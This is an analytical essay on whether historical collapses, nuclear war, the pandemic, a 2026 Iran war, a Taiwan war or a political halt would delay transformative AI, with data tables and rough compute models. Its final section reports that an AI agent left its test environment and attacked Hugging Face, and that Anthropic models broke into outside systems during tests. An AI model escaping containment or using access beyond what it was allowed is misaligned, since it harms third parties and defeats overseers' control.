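The study's measure of frequency weakens the finding. For each downturn, it divides the number of downturns so far in that region by the length of the current one, so a region's third downturn scores ten times higher if it lasts 50 years than if it lasts 500. Short downturns may well be shallower and easier to recover from, so part of the association could come from the formula. If the finding holds, it still gives only limited reason for optimism today, because the modern world has no experience of recovering from a collapse of global trade.

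### Who gained when states fell

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp surveys the lifespans of more than 440 societies over 5,000 years. He argues that many early states relied on grain and labor taken from their subjects, so their collapse often left ordinary people freer and healthier. For example, skeletons from after the fall of Rome tend to be taller than earlier ones. Kemp doesn't expect a modern collapse to bring the same benefit, because few people today can produce their own food and some governments have nuclear weapons.

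Other historians take a much darker view. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), Bryan Ward-Perkins showed that good pottery and tiled roofs, which even modest Roman households had owned, became rare across much of the west, and that cattle became smaller. Taller skeletons also provide little evidence about people who died young in the upheaval. After a large loss of population, survivors have more land each, as they did after the Black Death, and would probably eat better whether or not the state had oppressed them.

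Even if Kemp is right about welfare, a collapse that frees farmers from taxes can end the work that taxes paid for. Few Greek farmers would have missed Linear B, for example, but it took centuries to replace.

### Whether an industrial civilization would recover

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez concluded that a collapse probably would not lead fairly directly to human extinction. Catastrophes rarely strike every region equally. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) reports her finding that as few as 300 survivors might be enough to restore the population.

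A simple calculation shows why human extinction would be difficult to cause. Suppose 99.99% of people die, leaving 800,000 survivors in 80 groups, and each group has a 90% chance of dying out. The chance that all 80 die out is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, but a decade of failed harvests would threaten all of them at once.

But humanity could avoid extinction and still have no AI, if the survivors farmed without computers. Rodriguez's analysis leaves out the chance that technology would stagnate indefinitely.

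The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that industry would probably return after a collapse. Survivors would have productive crops, libraries and abandoned machines they could take apart and copy. The first farmers had none of these, yet people in several parts of the world invented farming independently. Industrialization is a weaker precedent because it began only once, in Britain, although other countries copied it within decades.

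MacAskill's main worry is coal. Early British industry relied on seams near the surface, and people have already burned much of the coal that is easiest to reach. If survivors rebuilt and then collapsed again, the next attempt would start with even less coal. Metals are a smaller problem, since ruined cities would contain huge amounts of refined steel and copper. Fertilizer may be manageable too, since *A quick review of resource depletion* cites an estimate by John Halstead that phosphorus reserves would last at least 6,000 years.

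Skills can disappear even while a country thrives. Around 2000 the United States wanted to make more of a secret material code-named Fogbank, which it used in its nuclear warheads, but found that it had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the experienced staff had left. Relearning the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, even though the country still had its laboratories, its money and samples of the material.

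Advanced chips would be far harder to recover. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors and lasers from specialist firms in Germany. Chip factories also need very pure chemicals, many from Japan. A society could therefore regain railways, antibiotics and electric light and still be decades away from the hardware that today's AI uses. Stored AI models might help survivors relearn old skills, but only while the existing chips kept working.

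### Deaths and food after a nuclear war

The most widely cited estimates of famine after a nuclear war come from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues. They modeled how smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and reduce harvests. The table gives three of their scenarios.

| War | Smoke (million metric tons) | Immediate deaths | People without food by the end of year two | Fall in crop calories |
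|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 7% |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | up to 50% |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | about 90% |

In every case, famine threatens far more people than the explosions kill. The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food, and better rationing or new food sources could reduce them.

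Researchers also dispute how much smoke there would be. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the smallest of these wars in 2018 and found that too little soot rose high enough to cool the world much. Supporters of the larger estimates replied that the simulated city contained too little to burn. The number of immediate deaths is uncertain too. In 1979 a research office of the US Congress estimated that a large Soviet attack would kill between 70 and 160 million Americans, depending on the targets and on how many people found shelter.

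The smallest war would be a humanitarian disaster, but it would leave nearly all chip factories standing and would probably affect AI about as much as the past century's financial crises and wars did. The largest would disrupt AI far more, because the leading chip factories and most AI researchers are in North America, Europe and East Asia, where bombing or famine would be worst. Australia and New Zealand could probably still feed themselves, but neither makes advanced chips. Their data centers might run for some years, until the hardware wore out.

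If four-fifths of humanity died, the population would have to grow fivefold to recover. At 2% a year, close to the fastest rate the world has ever reached, that would take about 81 years. At the 0.3% that Murray assumes for early Greece, it would take about 537 years. These figures cover only population, and chip-making might return sooner or much later.

### Looking for a threshold

Some people suspect that there is a threshold of damage below which recovery takes decades and above which it takes centuries. The cases so far don't show a clear one:

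| Case | Main losses | What survived | Time to regain the earlier level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombed Japanese cities | Housing | The state, most workers, undamaged regions | About 15 years (share of population) |
| England after the Black Death | About half the people | The state, skills, farmland | About 270 years (population) |
| Song China | Tens of millions of people, some industry | Printing, farming, government | 300 to 400 years (population) |
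| Greece after 1200 BCE | About half the people, palaces, writing | Farming, basic crafts | 400 to 500 years (population) |
| Western Rome | The state, cities, much trade | The eastern empire, the Church | About 580 years (lead pollution) |

How well a society recovered seems to depend less on how many people died than on who held its knowledge and whether anyone still needed it. England and Greece both lost about half their people, but English wages and technology improved while the Greeks forgot how to write. Millions of people knew how to farm, and they needed to eat whatever happened to the government. Only a few clerks knew Linear B, and they all worked for palaces. Advanced chip-making is more like Linear B than farming, although its specialists leave far more documents behind.

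Undamaged neighbors helped Greece recover, as they helped Japan. The Greeks eventually took their alphabet from the Phoenicians, whose main cities had escaped destruction.

Most of these recoveries also took longer because economies grew slowly before industrialization. Whether recovery from a modern collapse would take decades or centuries therefore depends mostly on whether modern growth could restart. Past cases cannot show whether it could, because no industrial civilization has ever collapsed.

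Five cases are too few to identify why some societies recovered faster than others. If each recovery was either fast or slow, a feature assigned to the societies by coin flips would separate the two groups perfectly one time in 16. The historian Alexander Demandt collected 210 explanations for the fall of Rome. If all of them were independent and unrelated to recovery speed, about 13 would still separate the groups perfectly by chance. The 154 downturns that Riris and colleagues studied are a much better sample, but radiocarbon dates can't show whether a population kept its government, its trade or its skills.

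## What the pandemic and the 2026 Iran war did to AI

The pandemic and the 2026 Iran war are more useful here than ancient collapses, which can't show how a chip industry responds to a disaster. Both struck while companies were training large AI models. Each is a natural experiment, an unplanned event that changes conditions much as a researcher would in a trial. AI kept growing quickly through both, but neither shock closed the factories that make the most advanced chips.

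### The pandemic and the chip shortage

World output fell by about 3% in 2020, its worst year since the Second World War. The main inputs to AI grew that year and in the next two:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chip sales | $412 billion | $440 billion | $556 billion | $574 billion |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | about $70 billion | about $95 billion | about $130 billion | about $150 billion |
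| Nvidia's data-center revenue (financial year ending the next January) | $3.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.6 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Operations used to train the largest published language model | 3 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^23 | about 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Some of these figures overstate the growth in AI. Much of Amazon's spending went to warehouses, and Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, owed part of its 2020 increase to buying a networking company.

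The chip shortage happened mostly because supply didn't keep up with demand. In spring 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and canceled orders, and chip factories sold the capacity to makers of laptops and game consoles. Car sales then recovered sooner than expected, but a new order for chips takes months to fill. A winter storm in Texas and a factory fire in Japan worsened the shortage in early 2021, and carmakers built millions fewer cars in 2021 than they had planned. Yet the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales, Units Shipped Reach All-Time Highs in 2021* (2022) reports that the industry shipped a record 1.15 trillion chips that year.

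Training compute did not dip either. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and GPT-4 took about 65 times as many operations to train, by the usual outside estimate. Compute therefore grew about 4.5 times a year, which is within Epoch AI's range for 2010 to 2024. In 2023, total chip sales fell by about 8% as customers used up chips they had already bought, while Nvidia's data-center revenue roughly tripled.

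AI had some setbacks during the pandemic. Google spent slightly less on buildings and equipment in 2020 than in 2019. Popular graphics cards resold for about twice their list price in 2021, partly because cryptocurrency miners wanted them. The high prices hurt university researchers more than large companies.

The pandemic was a mild test of how well AI development withstands disaster. It probably killed about 0.2% of the world's population in its first two years, compared with at least a third of Europeans in the Black Death. Taiwan's chip factories stayed open, low interest rates made data centers cheap to finance, and people working from home needed more cloud computing. The pandemic may even have helped AI by increasing the demand for computers.

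### How the Iran war cut off helium

The Iran war cut off a material that chip factories need. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz. A fifth of the world's crude oil and natural gas had passed through the strait (Wiseman, 2026, *IMF expects modest 3% growth*), and energy prices soared.

Qatar's Ras Laffan complex, the world's largest natural gas facility, shut down on March 2 after Iranian drone strikes. Helium is a byproduct of natural gas, so the shutdown also removed about 30% of the world's helium supply, Tom's Hardware reported at the time in *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*.

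Iranian drones also hit data centers. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* quotes a March 3 statement in which Amazon reported direct strikes on two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damage to one in Bahrain from a drone that landed nearby. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage. These were among the first military attacks to directly hit a major cloud company's data centers.

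### What helium does in a chip factory

Engineers build chips on thin disks of silicon called wafers, and much of the work takes place in sealed chambers with almost no air. Before using a chamber, technicians use a detector to check whether helium leaks through its walls. They use helium because its atoms can pass through gaps too small for other gases.

Inside the chamber, a machine lays down thin films by passing reactive vapors over the wafer. Helium carries the vapors without reacting with them. Other machines then cut patterns into the films or fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Both processes heat the wafer, and a near-vacuum hardly conducts heat away, so these machines feed helium, which conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen, into the narrow gap between the wafer and a cooled plate. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is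 a direct threat* explains that a temperature change of even a fraction of a degree can affect where the charged atoms end up.

Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, uses helium in 40% to 50% of its machines and in hundreds of production steps. Its president told CBS News that the factory would have to shut down without helium (*Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*). Neon could replace helium for some of the cooling, but the physicist Moses Chan estimated that neon might cost 10,000 times as much (Marketplace, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

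### How chipmakers coped

In March the industry expected serious trouble. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth warned that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move equipment and approve new suppliers, which could take months. The Swiss component maker VAT said the shortage was already affecting its production, according to Newsmax's *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026).

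The widespread shutdowns did not happen. Wang (2026) reported in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption by the end of July. In November, a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company closing a plant.

Stored helium gave the factories time. The South Korean memory maker SK hynix said it had several suppliers and enough helium in storage. Gas companies also drew on reserves in three underground salt caverns, two in the United States and one in Germany.

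Buyers then turned to American producers. South Korea had bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan relied on Qatar even more, for nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Customs data cited in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) show that by mid-July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for all three countries. American helium exports rose by 70%.

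Recycling probably helped less in the first months, because factories have to install equipment before they can capture and purify used helium.

Chipmakers could also outbid other users. They consume about a fifth of the world's helium, so the two-thirds of the supply that remained was more than three times what they needed. Spot prices tripled, but helium is a small part of the cost of a chip. Other users faced shortages. A University of Chicago laboratory that cools its research magnets with helium learned that its supplier would provide only half the previous year's amount. CBS News reports that the laboratory had to consider which machine to give up.

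The industry had plenty of warning, since Kornbluth counts this as the fifth global helium shortage. The fourth came in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine also disrupted supplies of neon, and South Korea began looking for other sources. Taiwan instead came to rely more on Qatar, which supplied 46% of its rare-gas imports in 2021 and nearly twice that share by 2025. Riris and colleagues found that ancient populations that went through frequent downturns coped better with later ones, but Taiwan's chipmakers became more dependent on one supplier after a shortage.

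The new arrangement is also fragile, because most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming. China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets this as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last.

### The war and helium supply in December 2026

The strait is still dangerous. According to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, Iran's top security official said on December 4 that it would stay closed until Iran's seven conditions were fully met, while the US government insisted that international shipping lanes were open. Oil still costs over 30% more than before the war.

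International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* gives two different measures of traffic. Ship trackers counted 5.4 crossings a day in late November, about 6% of normal, but the US military says it has protected more than 4,000 crossings in recent months. The trackers count only ships that broadcast their position, which may explain part of the difference.

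Experts also seem to disagree about how long the helium shortage will last. Kornbluth said in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that the shortage would probably end immediately if the strait opened. Qatar says that full repairs at Ras Laffan will take at least three years, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

Both could be right, because the blockade seems to matter more than the damage. QatarEnergy, the state company that runs Ras Laffan, said the damage would cut its annual helium exports by 14%. Since Qatar makes a third of the world's helium, that is only about 5% of world supply. The rest of the loss comes from the closed shipping route. But the 14% figure dates from the first weeks of the war, and the full extent of the damage is still unclear.

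### Growth and AI spending during the war

In January 2026, before the war, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3% that year. It lowered the forecast to 3.1% in April and 3.0% in July, then raised it back to 3.1% in October. The overall change was small because a large boost from AI investment partly offset the war's large drag on growth.

The IMF estimated the war's effect separately. Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that closing the strait would have cut growth by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had adapted. Countries used up oil reserves, rerouted exports and produced more oil elsewhere, which reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. At the usual rate of growth, the world economy makes up 0.3% in about five weeks.

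The energy shock was also much smaller than the one in 1973, when oil prices roughly quadrupled. The IMF expects oil to cost 41% more on average in 2026 than in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

The Gulf states fared far worse. The IMF expects output to fall by 16.7% in Kuwait, 16% in Iraq and 15.6% in Qatar, as Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports. If their populations stay about the same, these three countries, none of which makes advanced chips, will all meet Barro and Ursúa's definition of an economic disaster.

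TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, had its best quarter ever from July to September. Its revenue was $46.7 billion, 41% more than a year earlier and above its own forecast, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Chips made with its newest process rose from 3% to 8% of sales in one quarter, so the helium shortage did not stop it from introducing new technology. Revenue is an imperfect measure of output, though, because TSMC charges more for advanced chips.

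AI investment grew even faster. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by October they had raised that to between $720 billion and $740 billion.

The January plans are the best available guide to what these companies would have spent without the war, and actual spending is higher. But AI models improved quickly during the year and demand for them rose, so spending might have risen even more in peacetime. If the war kept spending 10% below what it would have been, the delay at a growth rate of 84% a year would be only about nine weeks, too short to detect in annual figures.

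### Signs of delay

The best evidence that the war delayed AI comes from the Gulf. In mid-September, Amazon's damaged data centers in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

The UAE is also redesigning one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. It had planned a single campus in Abu Dhabi that would use 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Now it will probably spread the data centers across the country, four people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials are also considering air defenses and putting some buildings underground. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named the project as a possible target.

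The redesign may cause a longer delay than any of the war's other effects on AI, but Reuters could not find out how long. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned. The first phase, with a fifth of the capacity, should continue with some changes to protect it from air attack. That phase costs $30 billion, about 4% of what the four American companies expect to spend in 2026.

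A delay in the Gulf also might not delay AI as a whole, because if chips are scarce, companies can install them in other countries. But when the shortage is of buildings and electricity, a late data center reduces the total computing available. There are signs of that kind of shortage. Microsoft lowered its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies delivered data-center capacity late, though those delays may be unrelated to the war.

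The clearest delays at the leading AI companies in 2026 were their own decisions, such as OpenAI's pause in training for safety work.

The war could still slow AI by making it more expensive to borrow. Higher energy prices have raised inflation, and the IMF warns about rising borrowing costs. AI companies are exposed because their earnings no longer cover all their spending. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that five of the largest technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on buildings and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. In a November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one big AI spender to announce a cut within six months. If one did, it would be hard to tell how much of the cut was due to the war and how much to doubts about AI's profits.

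A fall in AI investment would also hurt the world economy more now than before the war, because that investment has been offsetting the energy shock. Oil stocks are running low, and the IMF's forecast of faster growth in 2027 assumes that the strait will reopen by March.

The Iran war is good evidence for optimists that AI can withstand higher energy prices and the loss of a major supplier of one material. It is much weaker evidence about the loss of chip factories, for instance in a war over Taiwan. Chipmakers got through the helium shortage because other countries produced helium and other users could give theirs up. Few factories outside Taiwan can make the most advanced chips, and AI companies already buy a large share of those chips, so outbidding other buyers could not make up for the lost output.

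## Models of a Taiwan war and of a political halt

A war over Taiwan could stop most of the world's production of advanced chips at once, which the Iran war never came close to doing. No such war has happened, so estimates of how long it would delay transformative AI come from models and judgment, and they range from months to more than a decade. A political halt is just as hard to predict, but OpenAI's two pauses in training in 2026 show how one might begin.

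### Why AI chips depend on Taiwan

TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to CNBC figures cited in UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд* (2026). It makes nearly all of its newest chips, the 2-nanometer (nm) generation, in Taiwan.

It is also building factories in Arizona. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) reports that the plan has grown from a single $12 billion project in 2020 to ten factories, two packaging plants and a research center, for $265 billion. Most of this does not exist yet. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, gives dates for installing equipment, and tradingcenter.it's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) gives the production targets:

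| Arizona factory | Technology | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Installing equipment, with production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Under construction, with equipment due from September 2027 and production by 2030 |
| Fourth | 2 nm and A16 | In early construction |
| Fifth | Later generations | Construction began on December 4 |

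Apple expects the Arizona site to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. But that count is a poor measure of capacity, as tradingcenter.it points out, because the number of chips that fit on a wafer depends on their size. AI processors are among the largest chips made, so the same wafers would yield far fewer of them.

AI processors also need advanced packaging, which joins several chips in one module so they can exchange data quickly. TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, according to peoplenews.tw's *川普盛讚魏哲家「大人物」 台積電2650億美元布局曝最新進度* (2026). In 2025, Nvidia's first AI chips from Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for this step, so a war could delay even chips made in America.

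TSMC also has no spare capacity. At the December 4 ceremony, its chairman, C. C. Wei, told an audience that included the heads of Apple and AMD, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you."

### Estimates of the recovery time

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on LessWrong, cites one estimate that other companies would need about 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that the world's production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

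The estimates assume different losses. The 20-month figure is a guess at how long rivals would need to match TSMC, and it makes sense only if they still have working factories, suppliers and engineers. Even then, a company that could make an equally good chip might lack the factories to make as many. The 15-year estimate dates from 2022 and assumes that a war or an embargo removes Taiwan's whole chip industry, including the makers of specialized materials that Samsung and Intel also use. Other countries would have to spend trillions of dollars on factories and tools, and relearn TSMC's secret methods without the Taiwanese engineers who know them.

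TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that replacing most of Taiwan's output would take somewhere between 20 months and 15 years. Twenty months looks unrealistic because TSMC took more than four years to bring one factory from its announcement in 2020 to volume production in late 2024, in peacetime and with its own engineers. Fifteen years looks too long now that one Arizona factory works and another is nearly ready, and AI companies that already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year would pay a great deal for faster construction.

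Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect even a quick and bloodless invasion to close the Taiwanese factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said an invasion would leave them "not operable", because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Workers or either army might sabotage them. If the factories kept running, they might sell only to China.

Chip designers would then turn to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants. But a design made for one company's process doesn't work in another's, so engineers would have to adapt it, make new masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern) and fix the early defects. Chip designers would also be competing with TSMC's other customers for capacity.

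A blockade might do less lasting damage than a full invasion. The LessWrong essay suggests that China could instead blockade Taiwan, or seize some outlying islands, to win concessions. If the factories and their staff survived, production could restart once shipping resumed.

### A two-year chip shortage

To estimate roughly how a temporary chip shortage would affect AI, suppose the world's installed AI compute normally doubles every year, reaching 8 times its starting level in three years. A war begins now and cuts chip production by 80% for two years. Production then returns to its pre-war rate and again doubles every year.

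1. Call the starting compute 1. For compute to double each year, new chips must be adding to it at a rate of ln 2, or 0.693 a year, when the war begins.
2. The war cuts this to 0.139 a year. Two years add 0.277, for a total of 1.277.
3. Production then restarts at 0.693 a year and doubles yearly, so after s more years it has added 2^s − 1.
4. The total reaches 8 when 2^s = 7.723, which gives s = 2.95.

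Reaching 8 times the starting compute therefore takes about 4.95 years instead of 3. The delay is almost as long as the war because production loses two years of growth, offset only by the few chips made during the war.

Now suppose that algorithmic progress every year triples what each unit of compute achieves. Effective compute is the installed compute multiplied by the cumulative gain in efficiency. Without a war, it reaches 8 × 27, or 216 times its starting level, in year 3. With the war, it reaches that level after about 3.7 years, when installed compute is only 3.6 times its starting level but each unit achieves 60 times as much. The delay shrinks from almost two years to about nine months.

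### Research without enough chips

That result depends on the assumption that researchers keep improving their methods at full speed with few new chips. This is doubtful because they find better methods by experiment. A team with a new idea usually tries it on small models first and then on larger ones, since many ideas that help a small model do little for a large one. With fewer chips, a team can test fewer ideas and may be unable to test the best ones at full size. Kaplan's remark about the importance of compute for research supports this doubt.

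AI systems now do some of that research, and they run on the same chips. In a shortage, running more of these systems would leave less compute for their experiments.

Companies could adapt to some extent by moving chips from customers to researchers, though they would lose revenue that pays for the research. They would also have more reason to use chips efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, published several methods in 2024 that reduced the cost of training, although it still had thousands of slightly weaker chips.

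The next table repeats the calculation for three speeds of algorithmic progress and adds a 15-year shortage. Each entry is the number of years until effective compute reaches the level due in year 3.

| Algorithmic progress during the shortage | Two-year shortage | 15-year shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed (efficiency triples yearly) | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Half speed (efficiency grows 1.7 times yearly) | 4.4 | 8.4 |
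| None | 5.0 | 17.9 |

If methods keep improving at full speed, even the 15-year shortage delays this milestone by only a year and a half. Later milestones are delayed more, with the level due in year 10 arriving around year 15. If methods stop improving, the delay is about as long as the shortage. Improvement at half speed seems the most plausible of the three cases, but that is a guess.

These figures also assume that chips never wear out. If chips last five years, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume, an 80% cut lasting five years would leave the world with about 70% of the AI compute it had at the start.

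### The chance of a derailment

The first section gave Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate that AI has a 38% chance of avoiding five kinds of derailment before 2043. To show why forecasters shouldn't ignore rare disasters, they point out that an event that comes once a century has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Its chance of happening at least once in 20 years is:

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

If there are five independent events of this kind, the chance of at least one is:

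1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

But a disaster does not always delay AI, as the pandemic showed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore also estimated how likely a disaster would be to push transformative AI past their deadline. They repeated the exercise for 2100:

| Cause of derailment | Basis of the 2043 estimate | Chance of avoiding it by 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Judgment | 70% | 90% |
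| Delay caused by AI itself | Judgment | 90% | 95% |
| War | 40% chance of a severe war × 75% chance that it delays AI enough | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics | 5% risk from natural ones, 5% from engineered ones | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 10% chance of one × 50% chance that it delays AI enough | 95% | 98% |
| All five | Product of the rows above | 38% | 72% |

Most of the 40% for war comes from Taiwan. In 2021, six forecasters with strong records gave a median 14% chance that fighting between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. At the same rate, the chance over 15 years is 36%.

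Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also cite a figure of 71%, which they base on polls of international relations experts. On average, about 8% of the experts predicted a conflict in the following year, and an 8% annual chance compounds to 71% over 15 years. But the share of experts who predict a war is not the probability of one. If every expert thought a war had a 10% chance, none would predict it. The mistake has little effect on the final estimate, which is close to the lower figure.

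On depressions, they note that American patent applications fell by more than 40% in the 1930s and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. This seems to conflict with Field's finding that productivity grew quickly in the same decade. But patent applications cover only inventions that someone chose to register, so they can fall while firms make better use of older inventions.

### Objections to the estimates

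Multiplying the five chances of avoiding disaster is correct only if each one takes the others into account, because disasters often cause one another. The First World War contributed to the Depression, for example, and the Depression helped bring on the Second World War. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant their probabilities to be conditional in this way, but such probabilities are hard to estimate. If the disasters overlapped completely, the chance of avoiding all five would be 70%, the lowest of the separate figures, instead of 38%. Even then, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's overall forecast would be below 1%.

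Another objection is that a catastrophe would delay transformative AI rather than prevent it. Their own figures support this, since the chance of escaping derailment rises from 38% for 2043 to 72% for 2100, even though there are 57 more years for something to go wrong. They reason that by 2100 AI would have had time to recover from most wars and depressions. A short delay matters so much in the 2043 forecast because they expected that transformative AI, if it came by then, would come in the last few years before the deadline.

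Anyone who expects transformative AI sooner therefore has less reason to worry that wars and pandemics will delay it, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say. A 40% chance of severe war over about 20 years corresponds to 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. If three-quarters of such wars would delay AI past the deadline, the risk that war derails it falls from 30% over 20 years to 9% over five.

### Events since 2023 and the odds now

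China has not invaded or blockaded Taiwan. The five-year forecast from 2021 expired in July 2026 without the fighting it described. A 14% estimate meant that there would probably be no such fighting, so its absence is little evidence of whether the estimate was good. There has also been no nuclear attack, no new pandemic on the scale of 1918 and no depression.

The Iran war brought two of the dangers that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed, attacks on data centers and the loss of an input to chip factories. AI investment grew anyway. TSMC's first Arizona factory, which had not started production when they wrote, now gives the industry some protection.

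Bettors on the prediction site Manifold, most of whom use play money, have put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, according to the LessWrong essay. Those figures date from before mid-2026. They imply about a 19% chance of an invasion in the two years after 2027 if none happens before then. The figures probably exclude blockades, so the chance of a serious interruption to chip supplies would be higher. The essay's author considers 22% slightly too high and has bet on that view.

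*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also criticizes AI forecasters who leave out such a war or assume it would be fought over AI. China's leaders could attack for reasons unrelated to AI. The essay argues that forecasters can reasonably leave outside shocks out of a model, but that they should say so and estimate how likely those shocks are.

### How war could speed AI up

Wars also give governments a reason to spend heavily on technology, as the United States did on radar and early computing in the 1940s. Leaders who had paid little attention to AI might start secret national projects once fighting began.

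*AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies this reasoning even to a nuclear war, and argues that one is unlikely to save humanity from dangerous AI by stopping its development. It predicts that most people and most technology would survive, and that the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile than before. They would have stronger reasons to rush toward powerful AI and would develop it less carefully.

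The argument is persuasive about why governments would want AI after a large nuclear war, but weaker about how they could build it. They would still need chips, and the war would probably destroy or isolate the leading chip factories. When American laboratories accelerated research during the Second World War, American factories were undamaged.

In the earlier example of a smaller war, efficiency would have to grow about 5.6-fold a year during the two-year shortage, instead of threefold, for effective compute to reach its year-3 level on time. Researchers would have to make progress more than one and a half times as fast, with far fewer new chips than they expected.

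A war could also change which country leads. According to the LessWrong essay, the United States might keep much of its advantage, because China also relies on Taiwanese chips and the United States would still have Intel and TSMC's Arizona factories. A reader commenting on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* suggests instead that losing Taiwan could leave the two countries with about the same amount of compute. Neither would then have a large enough lead to slow down if its AI proved dangerous. Attacks on power grids and a collapse in trade could also delay AI development in both countries, according to another comment.

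AI progress may itself make war more likely, so treating war only as an outside shock is misleading. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* explains this as a commitment problem. A country close to a decisive advantage cannot convincingly promise never to use it, so a rival may attack before the country gains it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their estimate of the chance of war for a similar reason. If they are right, the risk that war interrupts AI progress grows as transformative AI gets closer.

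### How an AI accident could lead to a halt

Governments and companies can also stop a technology without a war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite biological weapons, human cloning and heritable gene editing as examples. Some halts last for decades, but others are short. American regulators restricted the sale of genetic tests directly to consumers in 2013 and relaxed the rules in 2017. With nuclear power, some countries closed reactors or stopped ordering them while others kept building.

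An accident could start such a halt by changing what voters, employees and governments will accept. The first steps of this process occurred in July and August 2026. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that an AI agent based on two OpenAI models left its test environment in mid-July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. More than 1,000 technology workers then signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

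OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the newest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's rules call critical.

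By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had resumed some of this work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, so at least one project was delayed for more than two weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said new models would still come soon but the pause would affect later releases.

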